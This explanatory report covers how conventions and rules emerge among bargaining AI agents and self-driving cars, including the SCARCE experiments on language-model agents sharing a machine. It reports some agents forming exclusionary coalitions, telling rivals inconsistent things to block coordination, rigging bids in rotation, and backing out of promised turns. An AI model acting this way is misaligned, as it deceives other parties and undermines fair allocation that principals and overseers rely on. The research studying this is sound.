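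Some runs settled near an equal split for everyone. Another settled after 225 periods, with about one bargain per agent in each period. Agents in that run split equally within their own group, but when the groups bargained with each other, dark agents claimed 70% and light agents claimed 30%. Neither group could gain by changing its claims while the other kept its own. A further run produced the same inequality between groups, but light agents also failed to settle on a convention among themselves. Some claimed 70% and others 30%, so many of their bargains failed or left part of the surplus unclaimed. In a population without group labels, agents in this state averaged about a quarter of the surplus, half of what an equal split would have given them.

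In the very long run, the equal split has an advantage because the unequal convention is easier to upset. An agent used to equal splits abandons its claim of 50% when 8 of its last 20 opponents have claimed 70%, while an agent used to getting 70% abandons that claim when only 6 of 20 have claimed 50%. The equal split is therefore stochastically stable when memories are long, populations are much larger than the memory length, and random claims are rare.

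The wait can be very long, however. Ten unlabelled agents, each remembering 13 bargains and making a random claim 10% of the time, took over 100,000 periods on average to move from the disorderly state to equal splits. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long labelled populations take to leave a state with classes, because this happened too rarely even in small populations. Software can bargain much faster than people, but the waiting time grows exponentially with both memory length and population size, so speed alone may not help much.

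### Why a minority can end up with less

When two labelled groups are the same size, chance decides which comes out ahead. The odds change when one group is smaller. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) simulated this with agents that could claim 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. Within each group, claims that earned more than the group's average became more common. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in an equal split, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When the minority was 1% of the population, about 62% of simulations ended with the minority getting 4 and the majority 6, while fewer than 7% ended with the minority getting 6 and the majority 4.

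The division favoured the majority, although neither group was prejudiced or more skilful. Minority agents mostly met majority agents and had to adapt to them to earn well, whereas majority agents rarely met minority agents and adapted to them slowly. The outcome depended mainly on what the minority learned first. Against opponents who choose at random among the three claims, a claim of 4 always succeeds, while 5 earns 3.3 on average and 6 earns 2. The minority therefore soon learned to claim 4, and the majority gradually learned that it could claim 6.

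Biologists call this a Red King effect, in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the better deal. O'Connor reproduced it with agents that each learn from their own recent meetings, as those of Axtell and colleagues do, and found that it could be even stronger than in Bruner's simulations. When agents could claim 4.5, 5 or 5.5, the larger group became nearly certain to get the larger share as its majority grew. O'Connor also connects the effect to Young's theorem, because a small group and a group with short memories both lose by reacting too readily. Being unable to react can also help in the game of chicken, where a motorist can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

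Learning quickly can also be an advantage. If the possible claims are 2, 5 and 8, a claim of 8 earns 2.7 on average against random opponents, while a claim of 2 earns 2. O'Connor found that faster learners had the advantage when the low claim was 1 or 2 out of 10, and when agents could choose among nine claims from 10% to 90%. The advantage was fairly small, and with a low claim of 1 or 2, most simulations ended in an equal split.

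Bruner found a clearer reversal in a game where two groups want to meet but prefer different places, which has the same structure as the booking problem. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of simulations. Small firms might therefore do well under conventions about booking procedures and badly under conventions about prices.

The disadvantage disappeared when the same proportion of each group revised its behaviour in every round, because both groups then adapted equally fast. It also depended on agents recognising which group they were dealing with. With a minority of 25%, the disadvantage persisted only if agents read the labels correctly more than 95% of the time. Below that, an equal split became overwhelmingly likely. Hiding irrelevant facts about principals from the agents on the other side of a market might therefore make divisions fairer.

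Three realistic additions to O'Connor's simulations made things worse for the minority, even where it would otherwise have had the advantage. One was aversion to risk, which makes low, safe claims more attractive. Another was suspicion of strangers. When agents could claim 3, 5 or 7, the chance that a 90% majority ended up claiming 7 rose from 20% to about 85% as more agents opened with a high claim against the other group. The third was an existing unfair norm, which a fast-learning minority soon accommodated.

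### Different preferences and different ideas of fairness

The agents in these models calculate a best reply, but conventions can also form through habit. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster and colleagues (2020) trained agents by trial and error, without explicit planning. The agents preferred different outcomes, yet they established conventions and switched between them, even against their own preferences when coordination required it. An agent that has been rewarded for conforming can therefore help maintain a convention that is bad for its principal, without ever having compared the alternatives.

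Besides habit and self-interest, an assistant may base its claim on instructions to be fair, and two assistants can follow such instructions in incompatible ways. Suppose a deal is worth 10, and the bakery could get 2 elsewhere while the driver could get nothing. The bakery's assistant takes fairness to mean that both sides gain equally compared with having no deal, so it claims 6. The driver's assistant takes it to mean equal payoffs, so it claims 5. The claims add up to 11 and the deal fails, although neither assistant tried to exploit the other. If each adopted the other's standard out of generosity, they would claim 5 and 4 and leave 1 unclaimed.

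Julian Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They argue that learning methods which produce cooperation when there is one obvious cooperative outcome can fail when there are several and the agents favour different ones. They propose building agents that can act on more than one standard of fairness. This makes agreement more likely, but an agent that readily accepts the other side's standard is also easier to exploit. The more reactive side in Young's model gets a smaller share because of the same weakness.

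### From simple learners to language models

Young's theorem and the simulations that followed it concern much simpler agents than today's language models, but some of their assumptions seem to carry over. Language models in naming games adjust to their partners' recent choices, as Young's bargainers do. Agents often know which firm or platform they are dealing with, so they have labels to act on. Principals also differ in how many past deals they can draw on, since a large platform may have logged millions and a new user none.

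A larger archive makes an agent harder to sway only if the agent gives each record equal weight, as Young's bargainers do. A language model that gives most weight to the latest few messages could be easy to sway, however many past deals it can look up. Its attitude to risk is also uncertain. That attitude could come from the principal's instructions, the model's training or a single phrase in the prompt, such as a request to secure a booking today.

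Mistakes are a bigger difficulty, because the theorem relies on them to select a convention. Young's bargainers err independently, but copies of one language model may all make the same mistake at once, and enough simultaneous mistakes could overturn a convention that independent ones would almost never disturb. The outcome also depends on the kind of mistake. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* analyses a related game under four assumptions about how agents deviate, including whether they do so intentionally. Each assumption leads to a different long-run solution, and one of these equalises the two sides' gains. Using this theory to predict a division for language models therefore requires first finding out how they err.

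The demand game also leaves out conversation. Each player makes one claim, and incompatible claims destroy the deal, whereas language-model agents can make counter-offers. Counter-offers make an ambitious opening claim much less risky, and so weaken the pressure to make safe, low claims, which puts minorities at a disadvantage in Bruner's simulations. Language models are also trained on many accounts of bargaining, so they are unlikely to start with random claims. Their training may initially incline them towards an equal split, which would make that split easier to establish. But they may also have learned which kinds of people usually get less, and in O'Connor's simulations such an expectation was enough to turn a minority's advantage into a disadvantage.

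## What rules do agents form when they bargain over scarce computing time?

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studies five language-model agents that repeatedly need the same machine and can message one another privately, whereas each side in the demand game makes one claim without communicating. The agents aren't told how to break ties or whether to return favours, but some develop rules for both. In 2026, one company's own agents also developed conventions outside an experiment, inventing signals to coordinate with one another.

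### Five agents and one machine

Each agent has to rebuild a computer program from only the compiled file and its documentation. It is not allowed to translate the file back into source code, so it has to run the program to learn what it does. The agents do all their running, compiling and testing on one shared machine, which only one agent can use at a time. The tasks are very hard, and no agent finished its first one before the deadline.

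In the standard set-up, an agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task. Credits buy only machine time, and the budget resets with every task. No turn on the machine can exceed 300 seconds. The clock stops while agents negotiate but runs while they wait, so an agent late in the queue can lose much of its 25 minutes to waiting. A run lasts up to four tasks, and each agent begins every task after the first with a report on the previous one and any notes it saved.

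A round of negotiation has four steps:

1. **Declaration:** Each agent that wants the machine states a position in the queue, a number of seconds and a bid.
2. **Reasoning:** It explains why it should get them.
3. **Private messages:** It can write to any other agent, which may reply.
4. **Ballot:** It ranks all the candidates, and a scheduler turns the ballots into a queue.

Every agent in the queue pays its own bid when its turn begins, whatever its position. The instructions tell agents to rank mainly by bid, but no formula enforces this. Everyone can see the bids, but agents are supposed to keep their remaining time and credits secret.

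### One round, from bids to schedule

In one round, five agents running on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, each asked for first position and 120 seconds. The agents are numbered by their tasks. Agent 5 bid 500, agents 1, 2 and 3 each bid 250, and agent 4 bid 220. The bids put agent 5 first and agent 4 last but left the other three tied.

Agent 1 proposed the order 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 to agent 2. Agent 2 accepted, noting that most of the others were already breaking the tie by task number or order of declaration. Agents 4 and 5 each offered to back agent 2 for second place instead, and agent 4 asked for support in a later round in return. Agent 1 then confirmed the deal and promised to back agent 2 for an early position next time if their bids were similar.

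| Position | Agent | Pays | Starts after, if every turn runs in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 0 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 250 | 120 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 250 | 240 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | 250 | 360 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | 220 | 480 seconds |

Under this order, agent 3 pays as much as agent 1 but waits four minutes longer. Agent 2 received a promise in return for its concession, but agent 3 received nothing and took no part in the messages that Kumar and colleagues published from this round.

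### Rules that outlast the round

Kumar and colleagues define an emergent institution as a rule, norm or commitment that agents devise themselves and that affects who gets the machine in later rounds. Agent 1's promise would qualify if it influenced a later ballot. The term is broader than "convention" because it includes a promise between just two agents.

Other experiments have a built-in procedure for making rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) asks agents that share a fishery to discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The agents can also penalise large catches or expel a member. SCARCE has no such procedure, and agents can punish a broken promise only through their ballots and bids.

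The simplest rule in SCARCE is a tie-break in which the agent with the lower task number goes first. One agent adopted it because every other agent could apply it without further discussion, which makes it a focal point, like alphabetical order in the booking game. Another agent later cited it as the group's established rule and placed itself ahead of agent 76. The rule favours the same agents throughout a task, but not necessarily throughout a run, because an agent's number can change between tasks. In one run, two agents were numbered 4 and 5 on one task and 11 and 9 on a later one, so the rule would have favoured the first agent and then the second.

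Agents running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used a longer list of criteria, ranking requests by bid, then shorter turn, then tighter deadline, and finally seniority. In round 31 of one run, the second and third criteria conflicted for the first time. Agents 66 and 67 had both bid 1,000. Agent 67 wanted the shorter turn (120 seconds, against 150 for agent 66), but agent 66 had the tighter deadline (152 seconds away, against about 225 for agent 67).

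Agent 66 argued that the "shorter turn first" rule would waste its turn. If agent 67 went first, agent 66 would get only 32 seconds, too few to be useful. If agent 66 went first, it could finish and still leave agent 67 with 75 useful seconds. By agent 66's figures, the pair would lose about a third of their usable time by following the rule. Agent 67 replied that it had given way under the same rule in round 19, and said, "A convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention." Two agents who had no time left and nothing to gain on that task sided with agent 67. Earlier rounds had been consistent with both "shorter turn first" and "whatever saves the most time", and the group continued the simpler pattern.

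### Favours, turns and coalitions

Other rules depend on who the partner is. In one GLM-5.3 run, agent 10 gave up first place in round 3 in exchange for agent 9's support at their next exact tie. That tie came in round 4, when both bid 350 for 240 seconds. Agent 9 reasoned privately that, under their standing alternation, it was now agent 10's turn to go first. In its messages that round, however, agent 9 asked to go first and told a third agent that it had put itself first on its ballot. The agents remembered the debt, but it is harder to judge how much it constrained agent 9.

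Economists have studied this kind of bookkeeping in two-player games. *Efficient Cooperation in Simple Strategies*, by Olszewski and Safronov, analyses strategies in which a player does a favour when the other player gains more from it than the first player loses. The player who does the favour in effect receives a chip that entitles it to a favour later. A player with no chips left must do a favour before it can receive another. The debts in SCARCE are vaguer. Agent 1 promised its support only if the bids were "in the same ballpark", which leaves room to argue about whether the debt is due.

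Even loose turn-taking is an improvement on older models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round of a game with the same structure as the booking game. People usually learn to take turns in that game. SCARCE agents can talk, though, so better models may not be the only reason for the difference.

Some agents also override the bids. In round 8 of a run with GLM-5.2, the highest bidder had offered 300 but yielded first place to an agent that had bid 250, which needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 left. The highest bidder could wait and still finish with about 163 seconds to spare, although it would pay more than the agent ahead of it. It cited a principle it had followed in round 6. By round 22, the group was using the same precedent to give first place to the lowest bidder, which had offered 90. This probably saved turns that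 would otherwise have been useless. But the rule relies on deadlines that agents were told to keep secret and that the others could not check, so an agent could exploit it by inventing an emergency.

Kumar and colleagues compare standing alternation with bid rotation, a kind of bid rigging that the U.S. Department of Justice defines as competitors agreeing to take turns winning. The FTC, a US competition regulator, gives the example of three construction companies that bid for work at a community college. They decided in advance who would win each contract, and the other two deliberately bid too high.

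That arrangement cost the college money. No one loses money in SCARCE, because the credits are worthless outside the game, and alternating only at exact ties need not change anyone's bid. However, an agent that expects to get the next turn anyway has less reason to bid what the turn is worth to it. The bids are then a worse guide to who needs the machine most, and if the credits were real money, the machine's owner would earn less. The agents also make their agreements explicitly, unlike sellers who collude tacitly.

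A coalition is exclusionary when an agent backs its partner over an outsider whose request and circumstances are similar. This happened in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In fewer than 1% of rounds, GLM-5.2 agents also told two other agents inconsistent things to keep them from coordinating.

### Which models make deals?

The study covered eight models and more than 1,500 agent records. The table gives the percentage of first-task rounds that included each behaviour. "Reputation" means acting with concern for how others will judge the agent later. "Shortest first" is an ordinary scheduling rule that Kumar and colleagues do not count as an institution.

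| Model | Reciprocity | Coalition formation | Reputation | Shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 1% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0 | 0 | 15% |

The last three are smaller models built for efficiency, and they made almost no deals. The paper adds up all the relationship-based behaviours to get a score of 79 for Opus 5 and between 0 and 4 for the efficiency models. One round can count several times in these totals, so the share of Opus 5 rounds with at least one such behaviour could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

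Kumar and colleagues conclude that these behaviours appear mainly in recent frontier models. The evidence that recency matters is thin, since Kimi K2.6 is the only older flagship in the comparison. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because both GLM models are smaller than Kimi K2.6. Reasoning effort alone doesn't explain it either, because Luna used a wider range of arguments when allowed to reason for longer but still made no deals. Some models may bargain more partly because they talk more. GLM-5.3 agents sent private messages in 62% of first-task rounds and Luna agents in 13%, so Luna had far fewer opportunities to bargain.

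The percentages come from labels that three language models, acting as judges, gave to each round. Another language model proposed the original categories, and the researchers cut them to 21 by hand. They do not report how often the judges agreed with a human reader. The labels also record only what agents said, so they do not show whether it changed the queue. If an agent was going to be third anyway and describes this as a generous concession, it has given up nothing, and the judges have to recognise that.

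The instruction to rank by bid is meant to rule out the possibility that agents invent rules only because nobody gave them any. It only partly does this, because bids can't settle an exact tie. Agents that break ties by task number are filling a gap in the instructions, while agents that put the lowest bidder first are going against them. The published percentages do not separate these two kinds of rule.

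### What memory contributes

Without memory of earlier rounds, GLM-5.3 agents stopped making deals. Coalition formation fell from 27% of rounds to 0, reciprocity from 18% to 0, and coalition loyalty and reputation each from 6% to 0.

Some of this drop follows from the instructions, because the prompt tells an agent with no history not to claim that anyone said anything earlier, or to act as though they did. That rules out honouring an old promise. The fall in coalition formation is more informative, because an agent can offer future support without remembering anything, and one of the paper's examples of a coalition comes from the first round of a run.

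The memory system also helps the agents establish rules. When the history grows long, a language model condenses it, with instructions to keep conditional promises, references to earlier rounds and any agreed rule for breaking ties, and to drop most other detail. The agents invent the rules themselves, but the system keeps them available to cite. Agents whose memory kept only prices and outcomes might form far fewer rules.

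When agents could revise their bids during a round, the share of negotiations in which they made or cited a rule rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. With fixed bids, it fell from 48% to 37%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that agents turned to rules to avoid the burden of constant rebidding.

### Does the richest agent win?

To test the effect of wealth, the researchers gave one agent 1,500 credits per task and the others 1,000. The table shows the richer agent's average bid and how often it won first position in the rounds it entered.

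| Richer agent's remaining budget | GLM-5.3: rounds | Won | Average bid | Luna: rounds | Won | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 66% | 78 | 45% | 472 | 44 | 84% | 1,136 |
| 33–66% | 28 | 25% | 239 | 3 | 33% | 300 |
| Less than 33% | 28 | 11% | 81 | 17 | 53% | 176 |
| All rounds | 134 | 34% | 342 | 64 | 73% | 842 |

With GLM-5.3, the advantage was large at the start of a task and disappeared as the agent spent its credits. The agent still won 34% of its rounds overall. An even share would be 20% with five bidders but 33% with three, and many rounds had only three or four, so the overall advantage could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

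Luna's richer agent kept its advantage. The paper attributes this to the agent rarely running out of credits, but its budget was depleted in 27% of its rounds, compared with 21% for GLM-5.3. A simpler explanation for its early success is that its average bid with a full budget was 1,136, more than any other agent could pay. One turn at that price would take its budget straight from full to depleted, which would also explain why its budget was so rarely in between. It may have kept winning with low bids because its rivals had also spent heavily.

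Two models are too few to show that deals protect poorer agents. GLM-5.3 agents make deals and Luna agents do not, but GLM-5.3's richer agent also bid much less of its budget at a time. First position also does not measure everything that money can buy, such as progress on the task. The richer agent affected the others' spending too. Among GLM-5.3 agents, average bids fell from the first task to the last when budgets were equal, but rose when they were unequal.

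### Do these rules help the group?

Kumar and colleagues say they have not established whether the institutions improve or worsen results for the group. To find out, they would need to relate the rules to missed deadlines, progress and each agent's share of machine time, and to compare the results with those of a central scheduler. The comparison with a central scheduler matters because *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups did worse with separate agents than with one agent serving everyone.

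The published rounds show that some rules can reduce the group's total waiting time. In one round, four GLM-5.2 agents bid 200 each for turns of 60, 120, 120 and 240 seconds, and a fifth bid 130 for 30 seconds. One agent proposed following the official rule, which ranks agents by bid, and breaking ties by shortest turn. The five would then wait a total of 1,080 seconds, compared with 1,620 if the longest turn won each tie. The official rule would still add to the wait, since ignoring the bids and putting the 30-second turn first would cut the total to 660 seconds.

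The case for personal deals is weaker. In the same round, an agent complained that "rotation deals" and late positions had ruined the previous task. It had waited more than 1,000 seconds, and the agent it was writing to had waited 772. But the reports that agents receive between tasks include instructions to abandon any strategy that did not lead to a finished program. Because agents finish almost no programs, they learn to distrust every strategy, including ones that may have helped.

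This may be one reason why agents drop their deals late in a run and outbid each other. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3.

Agents can also learn to compete less when they are short of time. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 agents deadlines of between 10 and 25 minutes. In the first task, agents with less time left bid 101, while the others bid 46. By the third task, those with less time bid 70, while the others bid 225. Their reasoning suggests that they had concluded they could not finish and saw no point in paying for a turn. This frees the machine for agents that can still use it, but a principal who wanted even a partial result would lose out.

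The experiments also do not show what happens when different models share a machine. If only some of the agents make deals, those agents could pass the early turns among themselves, and users of cheaper models would wait longer without knowing why.

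## Who gives way when the agents drive cars?

Agents that share a machine can exchange messages about who goes first. Two cars approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends have only a few seconds to settle this, usually can't communicate, and may never meet again. Human drivers rely on right-of-way conventions, and self-driving cars have to learn those conventions or develop their own.

### Two cars at a narrow passage

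Suppose each car can either go or wait. If only one waits, it loses 5 seconds. If both wait, each loses 10 seconds before one of them moves. If both go, they meet in the middle and each loses a minute while they sort it out. Each cell shows the seconds lost by car 1, then the seconds lost by car 2.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | 60, 60 | 0, 5 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 5, 0 | 10, 10 |

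There are two stable outcomes, and each favours one car by 5 seconds. If the cars have to guess, as the assistants did in the booking game, each goes about 15% of the time and loses 9.2 seconds on average. If the car that arrives first goes first, and each car arrives first half the time, the average loss falls to 2.5 seconds.

Arrival order helps because both drivers can see it and it gives them different roles, even though it doesn't change any number in the table. The biologist John Maynard Smith called such a feature an uncorrelated asymmetry. The side of the road can also assign the roles. If parked cars block one lane, the driver in that lane can wait for the driver in the clear one. The opposite rules would be just as stable, which is why right of way is a convention in Lewis's sense. Arrival order spreads the delay among drivers, while a rule based on the side of the road can make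 the same commuters wait every morning.

### What an assertive fleet gains

Suppose that one company's cars are easy to recognise and nearly always wait. With the figures above, a driver who arrives second gains by going anyway if the company's car gives way more than about 85% of the time. Once other drivers learn this, the company's passengers lose 5 seconds every time they meet one of them, instead of 2.5 on average. When two of the company's own cars meet, they lose 10 seconds each.

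A company can also program its cars to push in. A driver who arrives first does better to wait if there is more than about a 15% chance that the other car will go anyway. The fleet therefore needs to break the rule only occasionally to make others give way every time. Its average loss then falls from 2.5 seconds to 0, while other drivers' rises from 2.5 to 5. The total is still 5 seconds per meeting, so the fleet's gain comes entirely from other road users. A software update that everyone knows about can commit the fleet to going first, just as a driver in the game of chicken can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But if a second company does the same, cars from the two fleets will each lose a minute whenever they meet.

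Driving more assertively can also save time overall if the cars were too timid before, since two waiting cars lose 20 seconds between them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has given a similar reason for making its cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian describes a Waymo that started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change a bizarre step for a company with such a good safety record.

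The newspaper's account shows that Waymo changed how its cars drive, but not how much time passengers gained or other people lost. Waymo (2026) estimates that at least 841 people avoided crash injuries over its 270 million autonomous miles. That figure concerns overall safety, and the cars could be much safer than human drivers while still making pedestrians wait longer.

### How a driving agent learns which side to use

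Developers often train driving agents by self-play, in which copies of one program drive among each other in a simulator and learn from rewards and penalties. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In such games, a strategy in equilibrium with a copy of itself is also safe against a stranger. But driving has several equilibria, and an agent trained in one can do badly among drivers who follow another.

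In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to drive on a small grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents scored well within their own group, but worse when the researchers moved them into a group that drove on the other side.

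The remedy was to show the agent a few recorded actions from the group it would join. During self-play, the agent tried both to earn points and to make those actions likely under its own strategy. Twenty observations, two from each driver, were enough to steer it to the right convention, though far too few to teach it to drive by imitation alone. Self-play taught it to drive, so the observations only had to indicate which side of the road to use.

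This method assumes that the group already has a stable convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied only cases in which no agent had a reason to depart from the convention, and left conflicting interests for later work. Drivers' interests conflict at a narrow passage, since each would rather go first.

### Billions of kilometres without a human example

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that trained agents on a much larger scale than earlier work. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The agents never saw a human drive. Training rewarded them for reaching their goals and staying in lane, and penalized them for collisions, harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs.

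The weights on these rewards varied at random, so some agents drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. An agent could see the positions and speeds of nearby cars but not their goals or weights, so it had to cope with them without knowing how they would drive.

Agents learned to take turns merging, and to negotiate roundabouts and junctions without signals. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After a billion training steps (one step is one agent's move), only cars on the right got through. After 5 billion, cars could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, every car got through in all 100 trials, whichever lane it started in.

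Simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, when every agent was set to prioritise safety. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. These figures aren't comparable, because every simulated car ran the same network and so drove the same way. A test with other kinds of driver is more informative. The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on recorded traffic, in which a simple program moved the other cars along paths that people had driven. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the agent could have avoided only five of these collisions. They stress that all of this work took place in simulation.

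Agents can learn to avoid collisions without following local rules. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but smaller agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one case, so the agents must have used some other cue to settle who went first, though the experiment doesn't identify it.

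The agents had little reason to learn what the line meant, because the training reward had no term for it. They also got no reward for being considerate to pedestrians. They stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the agents usually passed behind, but in 15% of cases they drove across in front. The pedestrians in this simulator followed fixed paths, so they could not influence the convention. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own goals and rewards and trains them together with the cars.

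Some of the agents' failures came from relying on others to cooperate. In tests on another simulator, an agent would pull out to overtake as another car approached. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. The same deadlock occurs at the narrow passage when both drivers go.

A careful driver also can't fully protect itself from a careless one. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car from the tenth of the population that put the least weight on avoiding them, although such cars appear in only about a fifth of all possible pairs. The other driver's level of care made little difference. An assertive fleet could therefore endanger other people as well as delay them.

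### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the idea behind the left-and-right experiment to much more realistic traffic. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving. Then they trained a second network by self-play, penalizing it for straying too far from what the first would do. The only other reward was 1 point for reaching the goal, and the only other penalty was a loss of 1 point for colliding or leaving the road.

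They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios, among replays of recorded human traffic.

| Training | Human data | Collisions the agent caused | Collisions among copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

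With half an hour of driving data, the agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions, and more data barely helped. The agent in the last row, which had mainly learned to copy people, did fairly well among recorded human drivers but badly among copies of itself, because it had never practised with partners that react.

The agents trained with human data kept a greater distance, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. As a result, they took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a scenario, compared with 3.8 for agents trained without human data. They also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios versus 0.6%. In the 200 hardest scenarios, they still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

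The test can establish only so much because recorded drivers cannot react to the car, for example by braking when it is aggressive or taking advantage when it gives way. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that results on real roads may differ. If people learned that these cars give way, some might start pushing in, and the company would have a reason to make its cars more assertive.

*SPACeR* (2025) also warns that self-play agents may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and keeps their behaviour close to that of a large model of human driving.

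### When the fleets have different owners

Companies that train their cars separately are like the groups that learned to drive on different sides. Each company's cars may coordinate perfectly with one another and still clash with a competitor's. Training on human driving should make the fleets behave more alike, at least where people have a clear convention. It will help less where people negotiate case by case, such as at a narrow passage.

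Evidence from real roads does not yet show whether fleets with different owners develop conventions for giving way to each other. The Wall Street Journal and Waymo both describe a single owner's fleet driving among people, and neither reports such a convention. The self-play results don't settle the question either, because copies of one network usually drive all the cars that learn. To find a convention between fleets, a researcher would need records of who gave way when two companies' cars met, and would have to check whether the pattern differed from how each fleet treats other drivers.

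### Three rules for a junction without lights

A junction can also have an explicit rule that the cars' software follows. Researchers have proposed three main kinds: auctions, karma, and first come, first served.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replaced traffic lights with reservations. A program called the intersection manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles. It then handles each car as follows:

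1. The approaching car asks for the space and time it needs to cross.
2. The manager checks whether the request conflicts with an earlier reservation.
3. If there is no conflict, the manager grants the request, and the car tries to arrive on schedule.
4. If there is a conflict, the manager refuses, and the car can ask again later.

In simulations with balanced traffic and only autonomous cars, letting cars reserve space in an intersection drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights, according to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024). Fajardo, Au and colleagues also found significantly shorter delays than with a traditional signal. If two cars need the same tiles of the intersection, the one that asks first gets them, according to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014). A car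 with better software could therefore gain an advantage by asking as early as the intersection manager allows, even over a car that arrives before it.

This rule needs very little information, but it ignores how urgent a trip is. An extension in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* gives priority to emergency vehicles without delaying others much, though an ordinary car taking someone to hospital would presumably not qualify.

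Auctions let drivers show urgency by bidding money. *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, by Carlino, Boyles and Stone, explores holding an auction at every junction to decide the order in which cars cross. People could not bid while driving, but software can do it for them. In one version, cars further back in a lane can add to the front car's bid, since they can't move until it does. Such help may be needed, because simulations have found that queues often prevent a car from shortening its trip by bidding high. A comparison with first come, first served suggested that the benefits of auctions came from their randomness.

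A karma mechanism replaces money with points that drivers can't buy. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) gave each car a balance between 0 and 12 points. When two cars meet, each bids some of its points. The higher bidder goes first and gives the points it bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. Unlike ordinary turn-taking, this works among strangers, because a car that gives way to one can use the points it earns to go ahead of another.

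Censi and colleagues designed only the rules, and calculated how self-interested cars would bid. They then simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods. Each car was urgent half the time, and a delay carried a penalty of 3 if it was urgent and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random which car gave way would produce an average penalty of 1.5 per meeting, while a controller that knew which cars were urgent could reduce this to 0.75. Karma came very close to the controller's result when cars valued their next meeting at 85% of the current one. It also spread the penalties more evenly than a controller that looked only at urgency. Cars that gave no weight to future meetings bid everything whenever they were urgent, and the result was much worse, though still better than choosing at random.

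Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, compared giving points to the other agent with putting them into a shared pool. In their main example, the penalty for a delay was usually 1 but occasionally 10. Both versions came close to the best possible efficiency when agents valued the future highly. The pool worked better among short-sighted agents because it kept them from running out of points, but it requires central accounts.

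### An emergency and a full wallet

Suppose a poorer driver has an emergency and would pay £3 to go first, while a richer driver is in no hurry but would pay £5. On the scale Elokda and colleagues use, the delay rates 10 for the poorer driver and 1 for the richer driver. The poorer driver should go first based on urgency, but the richer driver can easily afford £5 to save a few seconds.

Under first come, first served, whoever asks first goes first, regardless of the emergency. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the richer driver goes first and pays £3. The poorer driver waits, and gets nothing unless the organiser shares out the money.

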